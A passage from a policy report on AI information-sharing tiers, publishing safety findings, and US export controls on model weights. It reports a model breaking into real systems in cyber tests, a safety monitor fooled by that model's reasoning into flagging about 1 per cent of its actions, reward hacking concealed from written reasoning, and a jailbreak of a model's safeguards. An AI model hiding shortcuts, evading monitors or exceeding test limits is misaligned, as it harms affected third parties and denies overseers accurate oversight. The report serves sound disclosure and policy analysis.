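The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from *incident reporting*, in which a company formally notifies an authority about an event that meets set criteria. It argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. That is probably true, but it is also convenient for the companies, which could end up discussing early warnings among themselves without telling any regulator. One way to limit this would be to make the duty to report depend only on the event, whether or not a company has shared information about it.

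### Published evidence of misalignment

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Like the report that a model deceived its testers, findings of misalignment are useful to customers and other developers, but usually of little use to an attacker once the dangerous prompts are removed. The case for publishing them is therefore stronger than for the first two kinds of finding. Two accounts from the autumn of 2026 show how much a developer can release.

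The first concerns cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's evaluation partner had built exercises that were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed on 31 August, and in September the company published a detailed assessment that added a fourth incident and corrected the first account.

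In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that this belief came partly from biased reasoning. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

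The researchers then restarted the model from various points in that run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

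The company had disclosed the incidents quickly and, as a result, got the explanation wrong. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they require a complete analysis before one is ready. A developer can avoid some of this trouble by first publishing what happened and whom it affected, and leaving the explanation for a later report.

Anthropic released the full record of the PyPI incident so others could test its conclusions. It also agreed to give METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Outside scrutiny matters because a company investigating itself chooses which experiments to run and which to describe.

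The assessment also disclosed a weakness that the company had not finished fixing. One of the company's monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model to look for sabotage and recklessness, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. The figure rose to about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, which had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

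Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, the company might have kept this private until the repair was ready. Early publication seems defensible, because other developers may rely on similar monitors and a criminal could do little with the information. The company was also running an additional monitor in the meantime. A more unusual risk is that the report could end up in training data, where a later model could learn about the blind spot in a monitor meant to catch misbehaving models. A canary string would help keep the report out of the training data of developers that filter on it.

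The second account comes from Google. On 13 October 2026 it published a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the same month it released a long report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Part of the report describes a training error involving *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high grade by a shortcut without doing the task as intended. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

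To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. In the passage Cheng quotes, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the two measures can be combined, the number of unmentioned shortcuts grew about fourfold (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

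Any developer that trains models to reason in writing can check for this mistake and remove it. Attackers gain almost nothing from the account, so it belongs in the public tier. The finding was also easy to publish because Google could say that the run it analysed had not produced a model that customers use. Publishing an equally useful finding about a bestselling product would be a harder test of a company's willingness to disclose.

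Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. The criteria would be most useful if the company published them in advance, because outsiders could then ask why an expected report had not appeared.

### Evidence of faster AI research

If a developer's models begin to speed up its own research substantially, governments may have less time than they expect to prepare for more capable systems. The developer may also need to protect its weights better. There is no patch for this, but people can respond by tightening security, slowing down or changing the law.

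A developer can publish how fast its research is moving without explaining why. Publishing an estimate that research now moves twice as fast would warn governments and reveal little to rivals, though it might encourage rivals to hurry. Rivals could learn a great deal more from records of which experiments the models design best and how engineers organise teams of agents. Those records may contain algorithmic insights, so they deserve the same tier as other valuable methods. Developers sometimes redact them from evaluators' reports for the same reason.

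The contents pages of Google's report list the finding that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and a second finding that some parts of the work are being automated while humans remain involved. The first finding is that something has not happened, so by the Forum's reasoning it calls for more openness. But much of the evidence that would settle it, such as how quickly the company's own projects progress, is likely to be commercially sensitive. The conflict is worse than in biology, where a negative result usually leaves little that needs to be kept secret, because outsiders may need to see the company's most valuable methods to confirm that they have not yet transformed its research.

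### Nondisclosure by default

Some researchers would go further than the Forum and keep every finding private unless somebody makes a case for releasing it. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, adopted this policy for most of its research, requiring an explicit decision before staff released a result. It hoped that its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about whether each new idea was safe to publish.

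The main argument for the policy is that a private finding can be published later, but publication can't be undone. The people who make a discovery may also be poor judges of its dangers, since they want credit for it and may not know how an attacker would use it. The risk grows when several teams have the same result. If ten teams each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a dangerous finding is safe, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. If each team also needed approval from an independent reviewer with the same error rate, the chance would fall to just under 10 per cent.

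Critics reply that this slows safety research. Teams repeat one another's work, outsiders can't correct mistakes, and new researchers have less to learn from. If Google had not disclosed its training error, other developers would have had to discover the same problem themselves, possibly in a model they had already released. Extra reviewers also block harmless findings. If a harmless finding needs two approvals and each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, fewer than half of such findings will be published.

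At the end of 2020, the institute reported that the main line of research it had been keeping private had largely failed. Openness might have exposed the problems sooner, or the ideas might have failed anyway. Outsiders who never saw the work can't tell which, so the institute's experience doesn't settle the argument over openness.

The objection that secrecy slows research is strongest for evidence of misalignment, which helps other developers most and attackers least. It is weakest for working jailbreaks and detailed threat models, because defenders can often act on a general warning. A developer could therefore withhold jailbreaks and threat models by default and publish evidence of misalignment by default, with any dangerous prompts removed. By a fixed date, perhaps 90 days after discovery, a named person should have to either release a withheld finding or justify keeping it secret. Otherwise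 a busy team could keep it secret indefinitely without ever deciding to.

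## Export controls and government thresholds for models

A developer sets its own tiers, but a government can restrict the same artifacts by treating them as exports. Government penalties are much heavier than any a company can impose, with up to twenty years in prison for a deliberate violation of American law. American rules matter most for AI because most leading developers are American. Under these rules, even showing a file to a colleague in the office can count as an export.

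### How an export category works as a tier

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Export Administration Regulations include a list of sensitive equipment, software and technology, and each entry has a code. In the code 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which here means technical information. An exporter works through the regulations in four steps:

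1. **Find the item on the list.** Most commercial goods are not on it and need no licence, unless they are going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted recipient or a forbidden use such as building missiles.
2. **Check the destination.** Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and a chart shows which countries need a licence for each reason.
3. **Look for an exception.** Some exceptions cover trusted countries or small quantities.
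4. **Apply for a licence.** BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.

A listed category therefore has a harm test and a list of permitted recipients, which are two of the four parts of a sensitivity tier. It has handling requirements only if an exception or a licence adds them. Most categories have no review date, so an entry stays on the list until officials remove it.

A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country. The regulations treat it as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If a French engineer on a work visa reads a controlled document in San Francisco, her employer has exported it to France. Telling her the same information also counts as an export. Once she has a green card, she is no longer a foreign person under the rules and can read the document freely.

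Export law restricts access by nationality, whereas a company's tiers restrict it by need and reliability. A French engineer may need a document for her work and have passed every background check, but her employer may still need a licence to share it with her. An American colleague who doesn't need the document can open it without breaking export law. A developer has to apply both tests, but should ask about nationality only where a control requires it, because American employment law restricts discrimination by citizenship.

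Two exclusions remove a lot of AI work from the export regulations. The first covers *published* information, which anyone can obtain and share without restriction, such as a journal article or a file on an open website. The second covers *fundamental research*, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. A project no longer qualifies as fundamental research if the researchers accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

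Under these exclusions, a developer may need a licence to give one foreign employee a copy of a model's secret weights, yet the same weights fall outside the regulations if the developer posts them for anyone to download. Officials can also more easily control a training method that a company means to keep from its rivals than one it plans to publish. The exclusions make more sense as a limit on what officials can usefully or lawfully restrict than as a judgement that published material is harmless.

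### Category 4E091

In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, BIS created the first export category for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that mostly concerned chips. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the category, 4E091, covered *closed-weight* models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size.

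The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), extended the control to weights produced abroad in data centres that used listed American chips. It also covered fine-tuned and compressed copies, so a company couldn't avoid the control by making small changes to a model.

A company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partner countries could receive controlled weights without a licence almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. It had to store them in a facility that met specified security guidelines. This exemption was much closer to a proper sensitivity tier than an ordinary export category is, because it set handling requirements as well as a list of recipients.

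BIS also added a warning for cloud companies. If a customer with a parent company outside the favoured countries rented computers to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad. A cloud company that ignored the warning risked liability for helping with an illegal export, even though it had never owned the model.

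The AI Diffusion Rule never affected anyone in practice. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime (Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*).

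The category stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. A new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government confirmed that it had never enforced the old rule.

No US export control category currently lists model weights. Developers still can't export them freely, because the rules on embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and forbidden uses also apply to unlisted items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also write to a company to require a licence for a particular item.

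### What the 10²⁶ threshold would have caught

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 H100 chips roughly 96 days, with each chip working at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Engineers can estimate the total before they start, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold. With 35 trillion tokens it would need 1.05 × 10²⁶ and would fall under the control, although nobody would expect it to be much more dangerous.

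The larger problem is that the threshold would have missed some of the best models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. If the government had kept and enforced 4E091, Anthropic could still have copied their weights to a foreign data centre without a licence under that category.

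Better training methods explain much of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier pace at which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Had that pace continued, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. More capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold every year. BIS could have adjusted the threshold, but it would have had to cut it by about a factor of seven in under two years to keep covering models of the same ability.

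Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high. Officials would therefore need access to developers' own records to find out who had crossed a threshold.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's first real attempt to control access to a model did not use 4E091, although the category was still in the regulations. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

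At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg later reported that the letter threatened criminal charges (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

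Nationality checks would have been hard even with more notice. If a service had 100 million foreign users and its identity check wrongly passed one in a thousand, it would still give access to 100,000 people who needed a licence. A nationality control can work tolerably well for a laboratory with a few hundred known employees, but it becomes a ban when officials apply it overnight to a mass-market product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users.

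The government was worried about cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that a narrow flaw in the safeguards was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

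Anthropic then repeated the Amazon work on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same things with products that remained on sale.

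This is strong evidence about the particular finding, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. It is weaker evidence about the wider risk. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. An official could reasonably have worried that people who had found one minor way around Fable's safeguards would find a more serious one. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had revealed no method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, although it expected that somebody would eventually find one.

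On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the capability was unique to these models, whether the department had tested others against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised concerns.

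A second letter, on 26 June, partly lifted the ban. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 was the less protected version, but the government could name everyone who would receive it and had no comparable list for Fable 5.

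On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. He wrote in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that neither model needed a licence any longer, even for deemed exports. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks. The company also promised designated agencies early access to future models that advanced capabilities relevant to national security.

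| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Shut off for all customers | Shut off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still shut off | Allowed for listed organisations and their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back in service worldwide | Back in service, with wider access still under discussion |

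Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. It is therefore unclear how much the new filter contributed to the government's change of mind.

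### Is remote access an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an *is-informed letter*, by which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. BIS doesn't have to write a general rule first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds that the letter cited:

- **Emerging technology.** Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
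- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground fitted the letter well. The members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for such a broad licence requirement.

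A more basic objection is that nothing was exported. Anthropic's customers send text to a model on the company's servers and get text back, but never receive the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

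The bill is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to settle a dispute about powers an agency may already have. The government also has a serious argument that a foreign intelligence service can use a model to find software flaws without having a copy of the file. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that treating a foreigner's use of a model as a deemed export equates access to a capability with receiving technical knowledge. He doubts that rules built to control things can govern capabilities, and considers the legal authority unsettled.

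The equivalence seems weak for most uses. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and someone who asks a model to tidy a spreadsheet learns nothing about how the model works. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not identify any such item. The argument is stronger for some answers. If a model gave a foreign user controlled technical information about a missile part, that answer could be an export under ordinary rules, whether or not access to the model counted as one. A control on such answers would be much narrower than a ban on every foreign user.

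Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government, arguing that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Legion had lost access because it employed developers in Canada. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that it also argued that no existing export category covered access to a model in the cloud. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No judge ruled on the government's theory, so BIS could try it again and another company could challenge it.

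In November BIS took a more conventional approach to a similar problem, Chinese companies' use of American chips through foreign data centres. Its rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, when the sender knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in arms-embargoed countries. The cut-off is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100s. BIS can require this licence without deciding that remote use is itself an export, because a physical chip changes hands or changes use. Remote use of a hosted model involves no such change when the weights stay on the developer's own servers.

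### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that set up a different approach to capable models. Section 3 gave officials sixty days, until 1 August, to create a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

The testing process is classified and measures only advanced cyber capabilities. Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government networks, makes the designation after consulting other officials. The order does not give a number, list of skills or amount of compute for the threshold. A model that was dangerously good at virology but poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

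Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The access must come with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against hackers and insiders. The total delay before a general release may be longer than 30 days, because trusted partners receive the model before any public release.

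Designation does not by itself restrict who may use a model. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Designation is therefore closer to a model risk level than to a sensitivity tier.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. This limit applies only to the powers that section 3 creates, so an agency can still use a power that it has, or thinks it has, under another law. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the order's voluntary spirit either, because under its final section the order creates no enforceable rights against the government.

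Lawyers at Ropes & Gray expected the secrecy to cause problems. If the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them, and the public cannot comment on them. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. The test questions need to stay secret, but officials could probably publish a general description of the threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network unaided. The White House has not published the framework.

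The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists weaknesses of a voluntary scheme. Such a scheme leaves gaps if a major developer stays out, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It would also gather sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, making those systems an attractive target, so a developer that takes part should want to know how the government will protect its material.

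The arrangement may not stay voluntary for long. Ropes & Gray warned that a scheme most companies join tends to become a standard that the rest have to meet. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. Anthropic's product was still offline at the time, so few companies would have felt entirely free to refuse such a request.

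### China, the European Union and Britain

China has controlled the export of some algorithms since August 2020, when it revised its catalogue of restricted technologies during the US government's first attempt to force a sale of TikTok. The additions included technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis. Companies need government approval to transfer such technology abroad through a sale, a licence or technical services. The catalogue lists algorithms by what they do and has no threshold for compute or performance, so it can cover a modest recommendation system as well as TikTok's. The control applies to transfers of the technology, but people abroad can still watch the videos that an algorithm recommends.

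The European Union and Britain keep lists of dual-use items that largely follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on exports of arms and sensitive technology. At the end of 2025 neither list had an entry for model weights. Both lists cover some tools for building or controlling software that secretly breaks into computers, but only tools specially designed for that purpose, so a general-purpose model that is good at hacking would not obviously fit.

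The EU's definition of an export includes making listed software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union. If the EU listed weights, a developer would need permission to put them on a server for customers outside the Union to download. The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule, under which a laboratory in Boston might need a licence to show controlled technology to a Brazilian employee on a work visa. A laboratory in Paris can usually show the same technology to a Brazilian employee who lives in France without a licence.

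### Compute or capability?

The Diffusion Rule restricted models by the compute used to train them, while the June letter and the executive order responded to what models could do. Capability is much closer than compute to the harm a sensitivity tier should measure. A compute threshold restricts a large model that is good only at translation and misses a smaller one that can break into a bank's computer systems. Kaplan's figures show that a compute threshold can miss frontier models, and better training methods will probably make such misses more common.

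Compute still has a practical advantage because a developer knows the figure before training starts, so it can prepare secure servers and vet its staff in time to protect the first checkpoints. The developer can measure capability only once there is a model to test, and by then many people may have had access to the weights. Compute is also a single number that an inspector can check against records of chips and running time, whereas two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about what it can do.

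Because results depend on elicitation, a model's measured capability can also cross a threshold months after release, even if its weights haven't changed. A developer that relies on a capability trigger has to retest whenever elicitation methods improve, and a regulator has to decide what happens to a model already in use.

Officials also have to decide what to compare a model with. Anthropic argued that Fable 5's reported behaviour did not matter much because other models could do the same, and it has proposed scoring such weaknesses partly by how much they add to what a user can already do with existing tools. This is sensible, since restricting one product achieves little if an equivalent is freely available, but it is also in Anthropic's interest because its competitors sell similar products.

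A relative test used alone would let danger build up in small steps. Suppose the best available model can complete 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model needs a licence only if it beats the best existing one by 10 percentage points. Twelve releases that each add 5 points would raise the figure to 100 per cent, and none would need a licence. A regulator would also need a fixed ceiling, and would have to accept that it will eventually apply to models no better than those already for sale.

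Another complication is that the same underlying model can be two quite different products, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To decide how to secure the weights, testers should measure what the model can do without its safeguards, since anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. To decide which customers should have access, they should test the product as customers will use it, including how well its safeguards hold up. By this reasoning, the weights behind both products belong in the same tier, although far more people can safely use Fable. The June letter failed to separate these two decisions because it applied one rule to both products and to every foreigner.

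Governments can use both measures by choosing which models to test based on compute and which to restrict based on the test results. The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to its own safety duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as systemic risks. A mistaken presumption does less harm because it leads to more scrutiny, not directly to a ban. Even this lower threshold will become outdated, so regulators would do well to add a cheap automated test for models below it.

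Some people object to any licensing of models. Licensing can slow defenders as well as attackers, and a government that can withhold a licence can use that power to favour one company or punish another. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether American courts would treat weights as protected speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A public standard, written reasons and a quick appeal would address much of the concern about favouritism, but would not remove the delay. A public standard would also be hard to reconcile with a threshold based on secret tests.

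Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, an existing holding category for technology that is not yet on the main list. This might serve as a compromise. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. An entry is public, applies to every company and expires after a year unless BIS renews it, so it would have a visible standard and, unlike most export categories, a review date. BIS would still have to specify which technical features made a model dangerous and decide whether to control the weights or access to them.

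Both triggers depend on the developer still controlling the model. Developers lose that control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If later tests reveal a dangerous capability, officials can still restrict the chips needed to run the model at large scale, but they can't recall the copies.

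## Labelling artifacts: a worked scheme

The law lets AI developers choose most of their sensitivity tiers. The four-tier scheme below is an example for an imaginary developer with 500 staff. No company has tried it, and its time limits and cut-offs are guesses that a real developer would have to adjust.

| Tier | Harm from disclosure | Readers | Main safeguards | Longest gap between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
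| Open | None worth preventing | Anyone | Protection against tampering | None set |
| Internal | Limited, and the developer can recover | All staff | Company accounts and devices | One year |
| Restricted | Serious | A named group for each compartment | Logged access, no personal devices, AI assistants confined to the compartment | Six months |
| Highly restricted | Severe or irreversible, to people outside the company | Named individuals | Separate systems, two people to approve any copy | Three months |

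Harm to the developer's business can't justify a label above Restricted. Without that limit, every team could argue that its work belonged in the top tier. The developer can still protect a valuable training method by putting it in a compartment with six readers. Each label also records the reason for it: public safety, test fairness, business harm or a legal duty.

### Eight steps

Suppose an engineer has to label a checkpoint that her team saved 40 per cent of the way through a $100 million training run.

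1. **Inventory.** She records what the file is, where each copy sits and what it derives from. She finds two backups, one on a server that nobody had listed.
2. **Harm test.** She writes down who would suffer from disclosure, how badly, and who would suffer from secrecy. A thief would save about $40 million but would have to spend another $60 million to finish the model. Nobody outside the company needs the file.
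3. **Tier.** The harm is serious but mostly commercial, and the half-trained model did poorly on tests for dangerous capabilities, so she chooses Restricted. When two tiers seem equally reasonable, staff choose the higher one for weights and the lower one for everything else.
4. **Readers.** She lists the twelve engineers who work on the run.
5. **Safeguards.** The rules for Restricted weights allow copies only on listed servers, behind a capped link.
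6. **Owner.** The head of the training run answers for the label. Ownership belongs to the post, so it passes to a successor when the head leaves.
7. **Review date.** The owner reviews the label when the run passes its halfway point or a test finds a dangerous capability, and after six months in any case.
8. **Appeal.** A colleague who thinks the label is wrong, or whom the owner has refused access, gets an answer within ten working days from somebody other than the owner. A panel from security, safety and research hears second appeals. The label stays in force meanwhile.

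If a review date passes without a decision, software lowers the label by one tier, having warned the owner a month earlier. But labels on weights, dangerous content and legally protected data stay in place, and the owner's manager gets the warning.

### Eleven artifacts

| Artifact | Tier | Reason | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights of the best model | Highly restricted | A thief could remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy | Models that anyone can download match its dangerous capabilities |
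| Early checkpoint | Restricted | A thief would still have to pay for most of the training | The run passes halfway, or a test finds a dangerous capability |
| Training method that halves costs | Restricted | A rival could use it on every later model | A rival publishes it, or three months pass |
| Private test set, without hazardous questions | Restricted | Leaked questions would inflate scores | The test leaks or the owner retires it |
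| System prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation | Internal, then Open at launch | Users can often coax it out of the model | Each new version |
| Unfixed weakness that unlocks weapons advice | Highly restricted | An attacker could use it today | Engineers confirm a fix, or 90 days pass |
| Misalignment finding, without the prompts | Internal for up to 30 days, then Open | Other developers and customers need it, and it helps attackers little | Staff finish checking it |
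| Working prompts from that finding | Restricted | They could help someone reproduce the behaviour | Engineers confirm a fix |
| Safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use | Restricted, with an Open summary | The full version shows where safeguards are thin | Each release, or new evidence against it |
| Summary of dangerous-capability results | Open | Defenders need to know the level of risk | A better testing method changes the result |
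| One day's training logs | Internal | They reveal little alone | Somebody asks for a large collection |

The safety case is the most debatable entry. Outsiders can't judge an argument if the developer withholds its weakest step, but an attacker may also learn from that step where to start. The summary should therefore state every claim and name the kind of evidence behind it, even where the evidence stays Restricted.

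### A summary that draws on three tiers

A manager writes a two-page update for all staff. It gives a published benchmark score (Open), the cost of the last training run (Internal), and a sentence explaining that the run cost half as much because the team reordered the data (Restricted). Under derivative marking, that sentence makes the whole update Restricted.

The manager could move the sentence to a note for the method's compartment and circulate the rest as Internal. Or she could write that "a new method" halved the cost, which discloses the result but not how the team got it. The method's owner should approve the wording, because the manager may not realise how much a rival could infer from it.

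The label should depend on the information in the update, not on every file the manager opened while writing it. Otherwise labels spread quickly. If a document draws on 20 sources and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being Restricted, the chance that at least one is Restricted is 64 per cent.

She should also list her sources, so that when an owner lowers a source's tier, software can find every document that inherited the old label and flag it for review. Without these lists, summaries of a source could stay Restricted after the source itself became Open.

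### Harmless logs that reveal a method

Each training job leaves a log of when it ran, how many chips it used and which dataset it was reading. A rival would learn almost nothing from one day's log, but if they compared six months of logs with the scores of the finished models, they might find that every successful run switched from web pages to textbooks at the same point, which could be the secret method.

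Restricting every log would make it harder for engineers to trace faults. In this scheme a single log stays Internal, but staff need the method owner's approval to export more than seven days of logs in any 90-day period or to combine logs with model scores. The limit has to apply to each person's running total, because a thief could otherwise export one day's log at a time. The owner knows best which combinations would reveal the method and should list them for reviewers. That list is Restricted and will probably be incomplete.

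Model outputs create the same problem on a larger scale. Thiergart and colleagues count them among the assets to protect, because an adversary could use them to reverse-engineer a model or *distil* it, which means training a copy on its outputs. The developer sells these outputs, so it can't restrict each one, but it can limit how many a single customer collects.

### When a rival publishes

Suppose a rival publishes a paper describing the method that halves training costs. The idea is now public, but the developer's exact settings may still save a rival months of experiments. Within five working days, the owner compares the paper with the company's own notes, lowers the idea to Internal and keeps the settings Restricted until the next review. The idea doesn't go straight to Open, because announcing that the company uses it would show the rival that it works at scale. Summaries that mention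 only the idea can be lowered too. The weights keep their tier because it depends on what a thief could do with the model.

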